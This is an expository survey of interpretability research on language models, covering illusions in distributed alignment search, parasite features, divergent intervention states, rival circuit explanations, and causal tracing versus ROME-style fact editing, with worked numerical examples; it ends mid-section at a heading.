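h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, output = 2h2 + h3.

The network's output normally depends only on h3. Unit h1 varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and h2 is connected to the output but is always zero. With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, swapping h3 changes the output from 1 to 5. Swapping along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 instead adds 2, half the difference in h1, to both units. The state (h1, h2, h3) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The two swaps give the same output for every base and source, so they have the same interchange intervention accuracy.

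Makelov and colleagues call a direction like h1 causally disconnected and one like h2 dormant. They expect to find such pairs in a transformer's MLP layers. An MLP layer expands the activations into a longer list of hidden units, and a weight matrix then compresses the result. The compression discards many directions, which make up the matrix's null space. Changing the hidden units along these directions affects nothing later in the network, but the directions can still carry information about the input.

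One example comes from the task of working out which of two people receives something. Distributed alignment search found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work on the model's circuit had found that this layer contributed almost nothing. The same method also found a direction for this information in a more plausible place, and further experiments confirmed that the model used it. The search can therefore find genuine features, but distinguishing the genuine direction from the illusory one required knowledge from outside the search.

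Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that using a null space need not be a fault. As Sutter and colleagues summarise the reply in *Parasite Features*, a faithful representation in one layer may overlap with directions that later layers ignore. For example, suppose h1 and h2 both equal x and the output copies h1. The two units always vary together, so we could reasonably say that the network stores x along the direction halfway between them. Half of that direction lies in h2, which the output ignores. But replacing the value along that direction with the value from an input of 5 sets both units to 5, just as an input of 5 would.

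We can distinguish this case from the illusion by swapping again without the ignored part. In the two-unit network, swapping h1 alone still changes the output to 5. In the three-unit network, swapping h2 alone has no effect because h2 is zero in both runs.

The three-unit network can also be described using the quantities h1 + h2 and h1 − h2, which both equal x. The output is the first minus the second, plus h3. On this description, the layer contains two real causes whose effects normally cancel, and the swap changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but find it implausible as a general account, because nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature would have to contain such a cancelling pair.

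### Parasite features

A direction that is irrelevant to the behaviour being studied can mislead researchers even if some part of the network uses it. Sutter and colleagues introduce the idea with a thought experiment about a language model that matches verbs to their subjects correctly. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. The model still continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is", but a researcher can find a direction along which swapping activations makes the subject's gender control whether the verb is singular or plural.

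Write the state as (number, gender), where the verb is plural if the number coordinate is positive and gender has no effect. Let the base be "the man", with state (−1, −3), and the source "the woman", with state (−1, +3). Both subjects are singular. If we swap the component along the direction at 45 degrees to the two axes, the calculation is

component of base = (−1 − 3)/√2 = −2.83

component of source = (−1 + 3)/√2 = 1.41

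change in each coordinate = (1.41 + 2.83)/√2 = 3.

The new state is (2, 0), so the verb becomes plural. The difference in gender has changed the number coordinate, although the network never connects gender and number.

If gender took the values −1 and +1 instead, the same swap would add only 1 to each coordinate and move the state to (0, 0), on the boundary between singular and plural. A rotation cannot amplify the difference, because the swap reads and writes along the same direction.

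Other linear maps can avoid this limit. Suppose we describe the state by gender and by number minus gender. The base (−1, −1) then has a gender of −1 and a difference of 0. If we swap in a gender of +1 and hold the difference at 0, the number must also become +1, so the new state is (1, 1) and the verb is plural. Changing the gender changes the number only because the experimenter chose to hold the difference constant.

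Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists under fairly mild conditions. One direction has to separate the inputs into two groups, and another has to control the output once the activation along it passes a threshold. The spread within each group must also be small compared with the distance between the groups. Suppose the groups are at least 2 apart, and members of the same group differ by at most 0.2. A map that transfers the whole difference then moves the state by at least 2 when the base and source come from different groups, and by at most 0.2 when they come from the same group. If every base is between 0.2 and 2 away from the threshold, the swap changes the output exactly when it should according to the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, but it requires the groups to be much further apart, as in the example with gender at −3 and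 +3.

A link between two directions is spurious only if the network does not make the link itself. Sutter and colleagues say the directions should be causally independent and propose two ways to recognise independence. The directions may concern unrelated features of the data, such as the subject's gender and the verb's number in English. Or the directions may not interact inside the network, which means that moving along the one that separates the inputs does not shift the boundary at which the other changes the output. Two directions can be independent without meeting either condition, because a network can process related features separately or compensate for an interaction.

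### Gender agreement and two-digit addition

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated all the activations, then applied a linear map to just two of the coordinates. The researchers swapped one of those two coordinates.

In the language model Pythia-1B, these maps made the subject's gender control the number of the verb, and they did so more strongly than rotations. The result was similar in Qwen2-1.5B. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did about as well as these maps, and at their best layers both made the intended verb form about 12 times more likely relative to the other. Rotations may therefore also find parasite features in some models, although Sutter and colleagues leave the cause open.

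This particular mistake would be easy to avoid. An algorithm that gives women plural verbs predicts "are" after "The woman next to the counter", but the unaltered model does not, so a researcher would reject the algorithm before making any swaps.

Addition is a harder case because the proposed algorithm gives the right answers. It adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately, and uses a variable to record whether to carry a one. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits sum to 11, so there is a carry, while 18 + 11 = 29 has none. Replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should therefore change 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of such problems. Earlier work using rotations had failed to find the carry variable in the model, but the more flexible maps seemed to find it.

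Sutter and colleagues then trained maps to change the answer by amounts from 1 to 9. A carry changes the answer by 10, so no sensible algorithm would use it to change the answer by any of these amounts. But for each amount, a map succeeded on at least 96.6% of the tests. The success with 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the carry in this way.

They also ablated the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. The model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random subspaces of the same size. About 45% of pairs of ones digits produce a carry, so we would expect far more errors if the model depended on this subspace for carrying. This result is not conclusive, because later components can compensate for what was removed. The model may also represent the carry non-linearly, as Sutter and colleagues point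 out.

In a third test, the researchers mapped how the output changes across the two dimensions by moving prompts to many points in the plane and recording the answer at each. For subject-verb agreement, a genuine feature, sentences lay in the region that produced verbs matching their subjects in number. For both parasite features, the two groups of inputs separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. Ordinary inputs from both groups lay where moving them had little effect on the answer.

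The problem also occurs in sentiment judgements. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". A map controlled the judgement through a feature that distinguished food subjects from entertainment subjects, and on average it made the intended label 37 times more likely relative to the other. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives that did not appear in training, so testing on new words would not have revealed that the map relied on the subject's topic.

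### States the network never reaches by itself

A swap combines values from two runs, which may create a state that no input would produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues call such states divergent and prove that swapping coordinates will almost always create some if the experimenter tries every combination.

Suppose a layer's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Such combinations are always natural states only if the set of natural states includes every combination of the values its coordinates can take separately. The only convex shapes (those without dents or holes) that meet this condition are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

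The hand-built network for hierarchical equality is an exception to the general rule if we swap the right units. Each pair of hidden units depends on only one pair of objects, so swapping either pair of units gives a state that some other input would have produced. Swapping h1 alone can give a state that no input produces. A swap gives a natural state when the swapped part can vary independently of the rest, but many properties of ordinary text tend to occur together, so swapping one of them alone may give an unnatural state.

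Grant and colleagues measured the divergence between altered and natural states in language models for three common methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and using Boundless DAS. They used earth mover's distance, the least average distance that the points in one cloud must move to turn it into the other. All three methods produced more divergence than there was among natural states. High accuracy did not prevent divergence, but divergence does not by itself show that the experimenters' conclusions were wrong.

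Some divergence is harmless. If the altered part lies in the null space of the next layer, it doesn't affect that layer's output. A later layer may also use only the sign of a quantity, in which case replacing 2 with 7 might produce a never before seen combination of activations without changing what the network does with the quantity.

Divergence is pernicious if it activates a route that natural states leave idle. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations, a, b, c and d, that feed three units:

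u1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)

u3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d).

The network answers "A" if the three units have a positive sum. The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates u1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates u2. The natural states for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the units. No natural state activates u3.

The average difference between the two classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now outputs "A", as intended. But u1 and u2 are both zero, and the answer comes entirely from u3, which the network never normally uses. The experiment therefore does not show that the average difference captures how the network recognises A, although it appears to.

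Such an effect can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, u3 also contributes to a third answer, "C", along with a signal from elsewhere in the network. In natural runs, the network answers "C" only when that signal exceeds 1.25, but after the intervention, 0.8 is enough. An experimenter who tested only contexts with signals below 0.8 would miss this change.

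Divergence matters if researchers claim to have found the network's own mechanism, but if they claim only that they can make the network answer "A", it does not matter that u3 is responsible.

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence by training the alignment map to produce states close to the average of natural states with the desired values. In an artificial task, this lowered divergence, measured by earth mover's distance, from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. Maps with less divergence also tended to work better on classes outside their training data. But the method reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and even a small remaining divergence could activate a route that is normally idle. Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell which kind an experimenter had produced.

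### A benchmark with planted pathways

Methods for detecting pernicious divergence are hard to test in an ordinary network, because nobody knows which interventions worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit responds only when activity along some direction exceeds the highest value that any benchmark prompt produces, so on those prompts only an intervention can activate it. If a successful intervention stops working when the experimenters switch off the planted units, it depended on the wrong mechanism.

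The models had to choose between singular and plural verbs or between "he" and "she". Liu and Chen scored each detector by how often it would rank a wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. An obvious detector measures how far the altered state is from natural states. Two such measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and no higher than 0.62 on the verb task. Successes through planted pathways were often closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push was enough to activate a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needed a larger one.

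The researchers' own detector restricts each unit in the layers after the intervention to the range of values it takes in natural runs that give the same answer, then measures how much of the support for the answer disappears. The detector scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their natural ranges. These scores overstate how well the method works, because restricting a planted unit that is inactive in every natural run effectively switches it off, which is nearly how the researchers defined a wrong-mechanism success.

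A more demanding version spread the pathway over 128 existing neurons and kept each within its natural range, so only their combination was unusual. In the three larger models, the detector's scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A variant that first moves the later activations towards similar natural ones raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but its score on pronouns in the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, was only 0.48.

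The benchmark also showed that a search for a successful direction can settle on a hidden pathway. When a planted pathway visibly affected individual units, at least 81% of distributed alignment search's successes on the pronoun task relied mostly on that pathway. On verbs, the share was at most about 7% in GPT-2, but between 17% and 76% in the larger models. Liu and Chen chose how strong to make the pathways, so these figures cannot be used to estimate how often the search goes wrong in ordinary models. The results still show that gradient descent will use a shortcut that is easier than the genuine mechanism.

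In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers during the search reduced the share of successes on the pronoun task that went through the planted pathways from almost 100% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When the researchers prevented the search from using the genuine direction, the penalty made false successes rarer but did not eliminate them. The success rate fell from 66% to 17% for one kind of pathway, but only from 34.5% to 30% for another, and at least 92% of the remaining successes still went through the planted pathways.

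The results for standard interventions are more reassuring in models without planted pathways, where Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on later units outside their natural ranges. But when they kept the search away from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on verbs depended heavily on such units. These are only possible cases of the wrong mechanism, because nobody knows the right one in an unmodified model.

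The low figure offers only limited reassurance. In a control experiment with the same threshold, the detector caught between 80% and 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the planted pathways pushed individual units out of range, but at most 2.6% when they did not. It also examines only MLP units at the final position, so it would miss pathways that run through attention heads or other positions. Its scores can be unstable too, as rerunning one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.76.

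### Which checks catch which failure

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the network with the algorithm before any swap | Algorithms that get ordinary answers wrong, such as the rule linking gender to verbs | Wrong mechanisms that give the right answers |
| Repeat the swap without the part that later layers ignore | Dormant pathways | Parasite features that use a direction with some other function |
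| Ablate the whole subspace in ordinary runs | Dormant pathways and parasite features that the task does not need | Features whose loss other components make up for |
| Map the output across the plane of a learned feature | Parasite features | Unusual activity in later layers |
| Measure the distance from natural states | Divergence | Whether the divergence affects the answer |
| Restrict later units to their natural ranges | Answers that depend on individual units outside those ranges | Unusual combinations of ordinary values |

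Ablation can mislead researchers if they remove only the direction they swapped. In the three-unit network with x = 1, setting both h1 and h2 to zero leaves the output at 1, which correctly shows that the network does not need them. But removing only the component along the direction halfway between them changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1). This activates the dormant unit, just as the swap did, and the output falls from 1 to 0, which makes the direction look essential.

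Some parasite features would also pass any test for unnatural states. In the example with gender at −1 and +1, the swap produced the state (1, 1), which is the state for "the women". The later layers respond as they would to an ordinary sentence about women, so restricting them to their natural ranges changes nothing. A researcher has to notice that a swap meant to change only the gender also changed the number to find the mistake.

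## Whether one network has one correct explanation

More than one explanation of the same network may pass all these checks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues investigated this using networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one. They often found thousands that met the usual standards of interpretability research.

### Every explanation of a small network

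The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It had learned exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways. For instance, it is 1 if "at least one input is 1" is true and "both inputs are 1" is false. A full explanation has to identify which gates the network uses and which neurons compute them.

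Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that can do the task alone. They tested every possible subset by deleting the rest of the network and running what remained, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, by choosing a threshold above which its activation counts as 1. An interpretation was valid if every neuron had the value that its gate would produce from the neurons feeding into it. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations.

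They also started with an algorithm and looked for its variables in the network. They tried only two algorithms, but both reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and there were 159 ways to match their variables to neurons. In another network of the same size, they tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth. Four matched perfectly, each in at least two ways. For example, either of two neurons could stand for "at least one input is 1". The tests therefore failed to single out a circuit, an interpretation of a circuit, an algorithm or a location for an algorithm.

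Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. But networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models are much larger than these networks but also have far more to learn, so we can't predict from these two trends how many explanations a language model would have.

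### How much the rivals differ

These counts overstate how many different computations the networks might be performing, because some of the competing explanations are nearly the same. Two of the four matching formulas, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are logically equivalent, and Méloux and colleagues match them to the same neurons, with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged.

Other rival interpretations result from describing everything in binary gates. The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and their thresholds show that each first-layer neuron's activation falls into three ranges, depending on whether none, one or both of the inputs are 1. The choice of threshold determines whether the neuron means "not both" or "neither". Describing the neuron with a three-valued variable, the number of inputs that are 1, would make this choice unnecessary.

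Some of the 24 interpretations differ only about situations that never arise. Suppose one first-layer neuron means "not both" and the other means "neither". A certain second-layer neuron can then be interpreted as an OR gate, which is 1 if either of these is 1, or as a copy of "not both". These interpretations disagree only when "neither" is 1 and "not both" is 0, and no input can produce that combination. An experimenter could force it by taking the first neuron's activation from a run on (1, 1) and the second's from a run on (0, 0). The result would rule out one interpretation, but it would concern a state the network never enters by itself.

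The 85 circuits are harder to dismiss as variants of one another, since each uses a different set of neurons or connections.

### Rival circuits in language models

Finding two good circuits for the same task is enough to show that neither is unique, even though nobody can list every circuit in a language model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this in GPT-2 for indirect object identification, the task of predicting who receives something, such as Juana when Kristi gives her the mango. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections, each of which carries the output of one attention head or MLP layer to a later part of the model.

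The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. Each produced the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, while two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of three connections, and they could still find good circuits after excluding any one of the three.

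Their results do not establish their conclusion that several mechanisms exist side by side in the model's normal operation. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though more than 90% of the second circuit's connections remained. If the second circuit were an independent route to the answer, we might expect it to have kept working. Perhaps the connections it shares with the first circuit are essential, or perhaps other parts of the model interfere with it unless they are switched off. In either case, a circuit that can do a task alone is not necessarily what the whole model relies on.

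Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, took groups of 12 neurons in three small language models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. One question asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from a question about who the main character is makes the model answer "Simba". Yavuz found 28 cases, across different questions and models, in which swapping the whole group's activations made the model prefer the wrong answer. In 17 of them, the group contained two subsets with no neurons in common, and swapping either one had the same effect.

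Two separate subsets can each succeed even if there is only one mechanism, because the neurons' effects roughly added up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for "Scar" by 1. If the preference starts at 5.5, any six neurons can reverse it, so we can divide the group into two halves that each succeed. If it starts at 6.5, reversing it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven overlap. The results fit this pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases in which the model had only a weak preference for the right answer, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cutoff for a weak preference after seeing some of the data, so this finding is tentative. It suggests that some subsets that look like rival explanations are parts of a single cause spread over many neurons.

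### Different circuits for the same task

Chen and colleagues searched for circuits that did not overlap, whereas Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found differences by running an ordinary search several times. They used a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. The task is the same whether the words are rare or common. They drew words from four frequency bands, plus a control set that mixed them, and extracted three circuits for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, the largest of which had 1.4 billion parameters.

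In that model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 36.6% of their combined connections, while two from the same band shared 38.5%. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently. The researchers also added the connections that appeared in only one condition to those that appeared in all five. Accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on the kind of words the added connections came from and by 73 points on the other kinds, so the supposedly specialised connections were almost as useful for other words.

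To check that their method could detect real specialisation, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. Ablation confirmed that six of the trained models used different components for the two rules. In all six, connections specific to one rule were useless for the other.

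The copying circuits were not completely interchangeable, however. In the largest model, circuits extracted with rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while those extracted with more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger. If so, some of the smaller circuits lacked something the model needs for rare words.

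In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the researcher's choices while keeping the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (again indirect object identification) fixed. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of search objective, ablation method, evaluation metric and other settings, all taken from published work. Just under half produced a circuit. A fixed program then described each circuit by the layers it mainly used and how many components it involved. Two circuits chosen at random had different descriptions 73% of the time. The most common description placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

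The circuits also got different prompts right. Mahale measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two circuits always succeed and fail on the same prompts and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance, given their accuracies. The kappa was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits cannot be interchangeable versions of one mechanism, contrary to what Bayat Makou and colleagues found for their circuits.

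### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies do not clearly conflict, because many of Mahale's circuits performed their task poorly. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy on the words used to extract it. Mahale's circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. A third had only 10, and circuits of that size were right about half the time, no better than guessing between two names. We would expect such circuits to disagree, so their disagreement is weak evidence about circuits that succeed.

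Circuit size also explains much of the variation in Mahale's descriptions. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the share of pairs with different descriptions fell from 73% to 27%. For random circuits of the same sizes, the share was 42%. The circuits found by the search therefore reflect something about the model, but not enough for different researchers' descriptions to agree reliably.

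The two studies' results for successful circuits are more similar than they look. Mahale's largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed with one another on 92% of prompts, but kappa was still below 0.05 because their few errors mostly fell on different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues reported agreement of 78% to 93% in the four larger models and took it as evidence that their circuits behave alike. But two circuits that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of examples. The Pythia circuits' average accuracy ranged from 88% to 96%, depending on the model, which would produce agreement of about 79% to 92% by chance. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that they fail on the same examples. Connections found with one kind of word also help with others, which is better evidence that the circuits do the same job.

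The two studies mostly measure different things. Changing the frequency of the words had little effect on what a circuit could do when the search method was held fixed, but changing the method had a large effect, partly because it produced circuits of very different sizes and quality. Both studies imply that a single search does not identify *the* circuit for a task, though neither tested a model with more than 1.4 billion parameters.

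Different circuits sometimes reflect different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of task variants, such as versions of the same task with different numbers of people. A circuit found on one variant often failed on the other, and in some pairs both circuits failed this way. A task that researchers regard as a single behaviour may therefore need more than one explanation.

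The answer can also depend on the size of a circuit's components. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components recur across examples of a task but differ little between tasks, while circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary from one example to the next.

### Indeterminate parts and indeterminate functions

Suppose several circuits in a model all carry out the copying task in the same way. Then "the model answered D because D followed C earlier in the text" is true whichever circuit we choose, but "the model answered D because of this connection" may be true of one circuit and false of another. So the causal claim is determinate at the level of function but not at the level of parts.

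Even then, some claims about parts have definite answers. An experimenter can cut a connection in the whole model and see whether the output changes. But there may be no answer to whether that connection belongs to *the* mechanism, because nothing in the model makes one of the circuits more correct than the others.

The problem is worse if rival explanations disagree about function. In the mango example, Kristi's name appears twice and Juana's once, so a model might answer "Juana" because it picks the name that appears only once, or because it picks someone other than the giver. If no possible test could separate these explanations, even what the model was doing would be indeterminate.

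But disagreements about function are usually easier to resolve than disagreements about parts. A text that also mentions Juana twice would help to separate the two explanations. Similarly, when two of Mahale's circuits produce different names for the same prompt, the full model's output matches only one of them, so the other is a wrong or incomplete account of how the model handled that prompt. The disagreements found so far are therefore better evidence that some circuits are inadequate than that there is no fact about which explanation is correct.

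### Living with rivals and eliminating them

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that scientists often accept this kind of underdetermination, in which the evidence fits more than one theory. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe motion using different basic quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Similarly, an explanation of a network may only need to predict its behaviour and help us control it.

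The comparison works well for the interpretations of the XOR network that differ only in their labels, but less well for circuits made of different parts. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability from a model has to decide which connections to cut and know whether the model could still do the same thing using the others.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. In the XOR experiments, it still left more than one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues question whether we should reject an explanation just because it uses one more neuron than a completely different one. They suggest stricter causal criteria, which would also require researchers to justify leaving the rest of the network out of the explanation.

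When rival explanations already have perfect scores, different interventions might help distinguish them, but more of the same tests will not. To find out whether two circuits are independent routes, researchers could remove each from the full model in turn, then both together. If the model fails only when both are gone, it has two working routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that, without ablating several circuits, they cannot tell whether a model has multiple routes or their search finds multiple descriptions of the same route.

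Researchers can also test only the connections in the circuit they propose. Many studies instead keep every connection that leaves a selected component, including those the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the connections common to all five conditions this way, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only those connections. The looser test can therefore make an incomplete circuit look like a full explanation.

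Replacing activations with values from similar inputs can rule out explanations that ablation cannot. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a model answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also made almost no difference. The model needed some signal from these neurons, but there was no sign that the signal depended on which city was the answer, as it would if the neurons carried the answer.

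## Whether finding where information sits shows what controls behaviour

The neurons that Yavuz selected in the capital-city experiment affected the answer, but there was no sign that they encoded it. Researchers who did early work on facts in language models paid little attention to this difference and generally assumed that they should first find where a network stores a fact and then change it there. Later experiments showed that a good place to change a fact can be different from where it is stored.

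### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding the internal states that let a model recall a fact. It compares three runs of the model on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.90.
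2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", before they reach the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability falls to 0.10.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the same noise but overwrites one internal state with its value from the clean run. The later layers then run as usual, and the probability rises to 0.50.

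The effect of that state is the restored probability minus the corrupted one:

0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

The noise lowered the probability by 0.80, so restoring this one state recovered half of the drop. Repeating the third run for every layer and prompt position shows which states recover the most probability when restored.

Restoring a layer can have a large effect even if the model does not look up the fact there. If layers 3, 4 and 5 merely pass the landmark's name to a later layer that looks up the city, restoring any of them could bring back the answer.

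### From tracing to editing

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements in the language model GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the most effective early state, in layer 15 at the last word-piece of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At this position, restoring the output of an MLP layer recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model work like lookup tables. On this hypothesis, these layers take in the subject's name and return what the model has learned about it, and attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

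They built an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), on this hypothesis. ROME changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer so that the subject's key returns a new value. As a simplified example, suppose the matrix is a single row of weights, (3, 5). The key (1, 0) returns 3 and the key (0, 1) returns 5. To make the first key return 7, we add the difference between the new and old values, multiplied by the key:

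(3, 5) + (7 − 3) × (1, 0) = (7, 5).

The second key still returns 5. Real keys overlap, so ROME also adjusts the change to disturb other facts as little as possible.

On a standard test of 10,000 facts, a model edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This only weakly supported the lookup hypothesis, because ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%. A harder test, using false statements the model would not have seen in training, was more informative. ROME's edits carried over to rewordings of a statement without spreading to other subjects, whereas rival methods failed at one or the other.

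### Tracing results and editing success

If tracing shows where to edit, editing a layer should work best for the facts that tracing places in that layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this fact by fact on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They took 652 facts that the model already completed correctly and tried to replace each with a false one at each of nine layers. They measured success by the rewrite score, which is the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest rise possible. For example, an edit that raises that probability from 0.20 to 0.60 scores 0.40/0.80 = 0.5.

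In layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Once we know which layer was edited, the tracing result for a particular fact adds almost no information about how well the edit will succeed.

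Almost all of ROME's edits succeeded, with average scores above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Its contribution was among the largest when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is what tracing itself measures. Tests with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and a different way of locating facts gave similar results.

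Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the other layers contribute. For example, if layer 5 adds 4 to the model's score for "Seattle" and an edit makes layer 15 add 6 to the score for "Paris", the model answers "Paris" even though its original knowledge in layer 5 is intact. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If so, ROME's success in editing a particular layer is not evidence that the model originally stored the fact there.

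Hase and colleagues think tracing is informative about recall because it shows which states carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas an editor wants to know where a change would best alter the output. Tracing was still of some use to editors because it drew attention to the last word-piece of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it targets that position than when it targets others.

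This defence is convincing within its limits, but it weakens the meaning of "located". "The model stores this fact in layer 15" suggests that layer 15 is the place to edit the fact, and a tracing result doesn't support that.

### Four meanings of "located"

Researchers who say that they have located some information may mean that they can read it from a state, that restoring the state is enough to bring back the answer, that removing the state does harm, or that editing there changes the model's behaviour lastingly. A small network shows that these claims are independent. It has five units and computes

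score = max(a, b) + d − 2e − 1.5,

and it answers "Seattle" if the score is positive. Units a, b and c are 1 if the prompt mentions the Space Needle and 0 otherwise, but c has no connection to the output. Unit d is 1 for any question about a city, and e is always 0. A clean prompt gives a score of 1 + 1 − 0 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the network answers "Seattle". Noise in the subject sets a, b and c to 0, the score falls to −0.5, and the answer is lost.

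| Unit | Can we read the landmark from it? | Does restoring it bring back "Seattle"? | Does removing it lose "Seattle"? | Can an edit there stop "Seattle"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| c | Yes | No | No | No |
| d | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| e | No | No | No | Yes |

Causal tracing would identify a and b, but changing only one of them cannot prevent the answer, because the other is enough to produce it. Ablation would identify d, which carries no information about the landmark. The most precise edit is to e, which carries no information and does nothing before the edit. An editor could change e's incoming weights so that it switches on for the Space Needle, without affecting other questions about cities.

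Ablation studies of language models therefore need careful reading. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that capabilities can be localised to attention heads and that ablating those heads removes particular capabilities. This is good evidence that the model needs the heads, but a head could be necessary in the same way as d.

### What a successful edit shows

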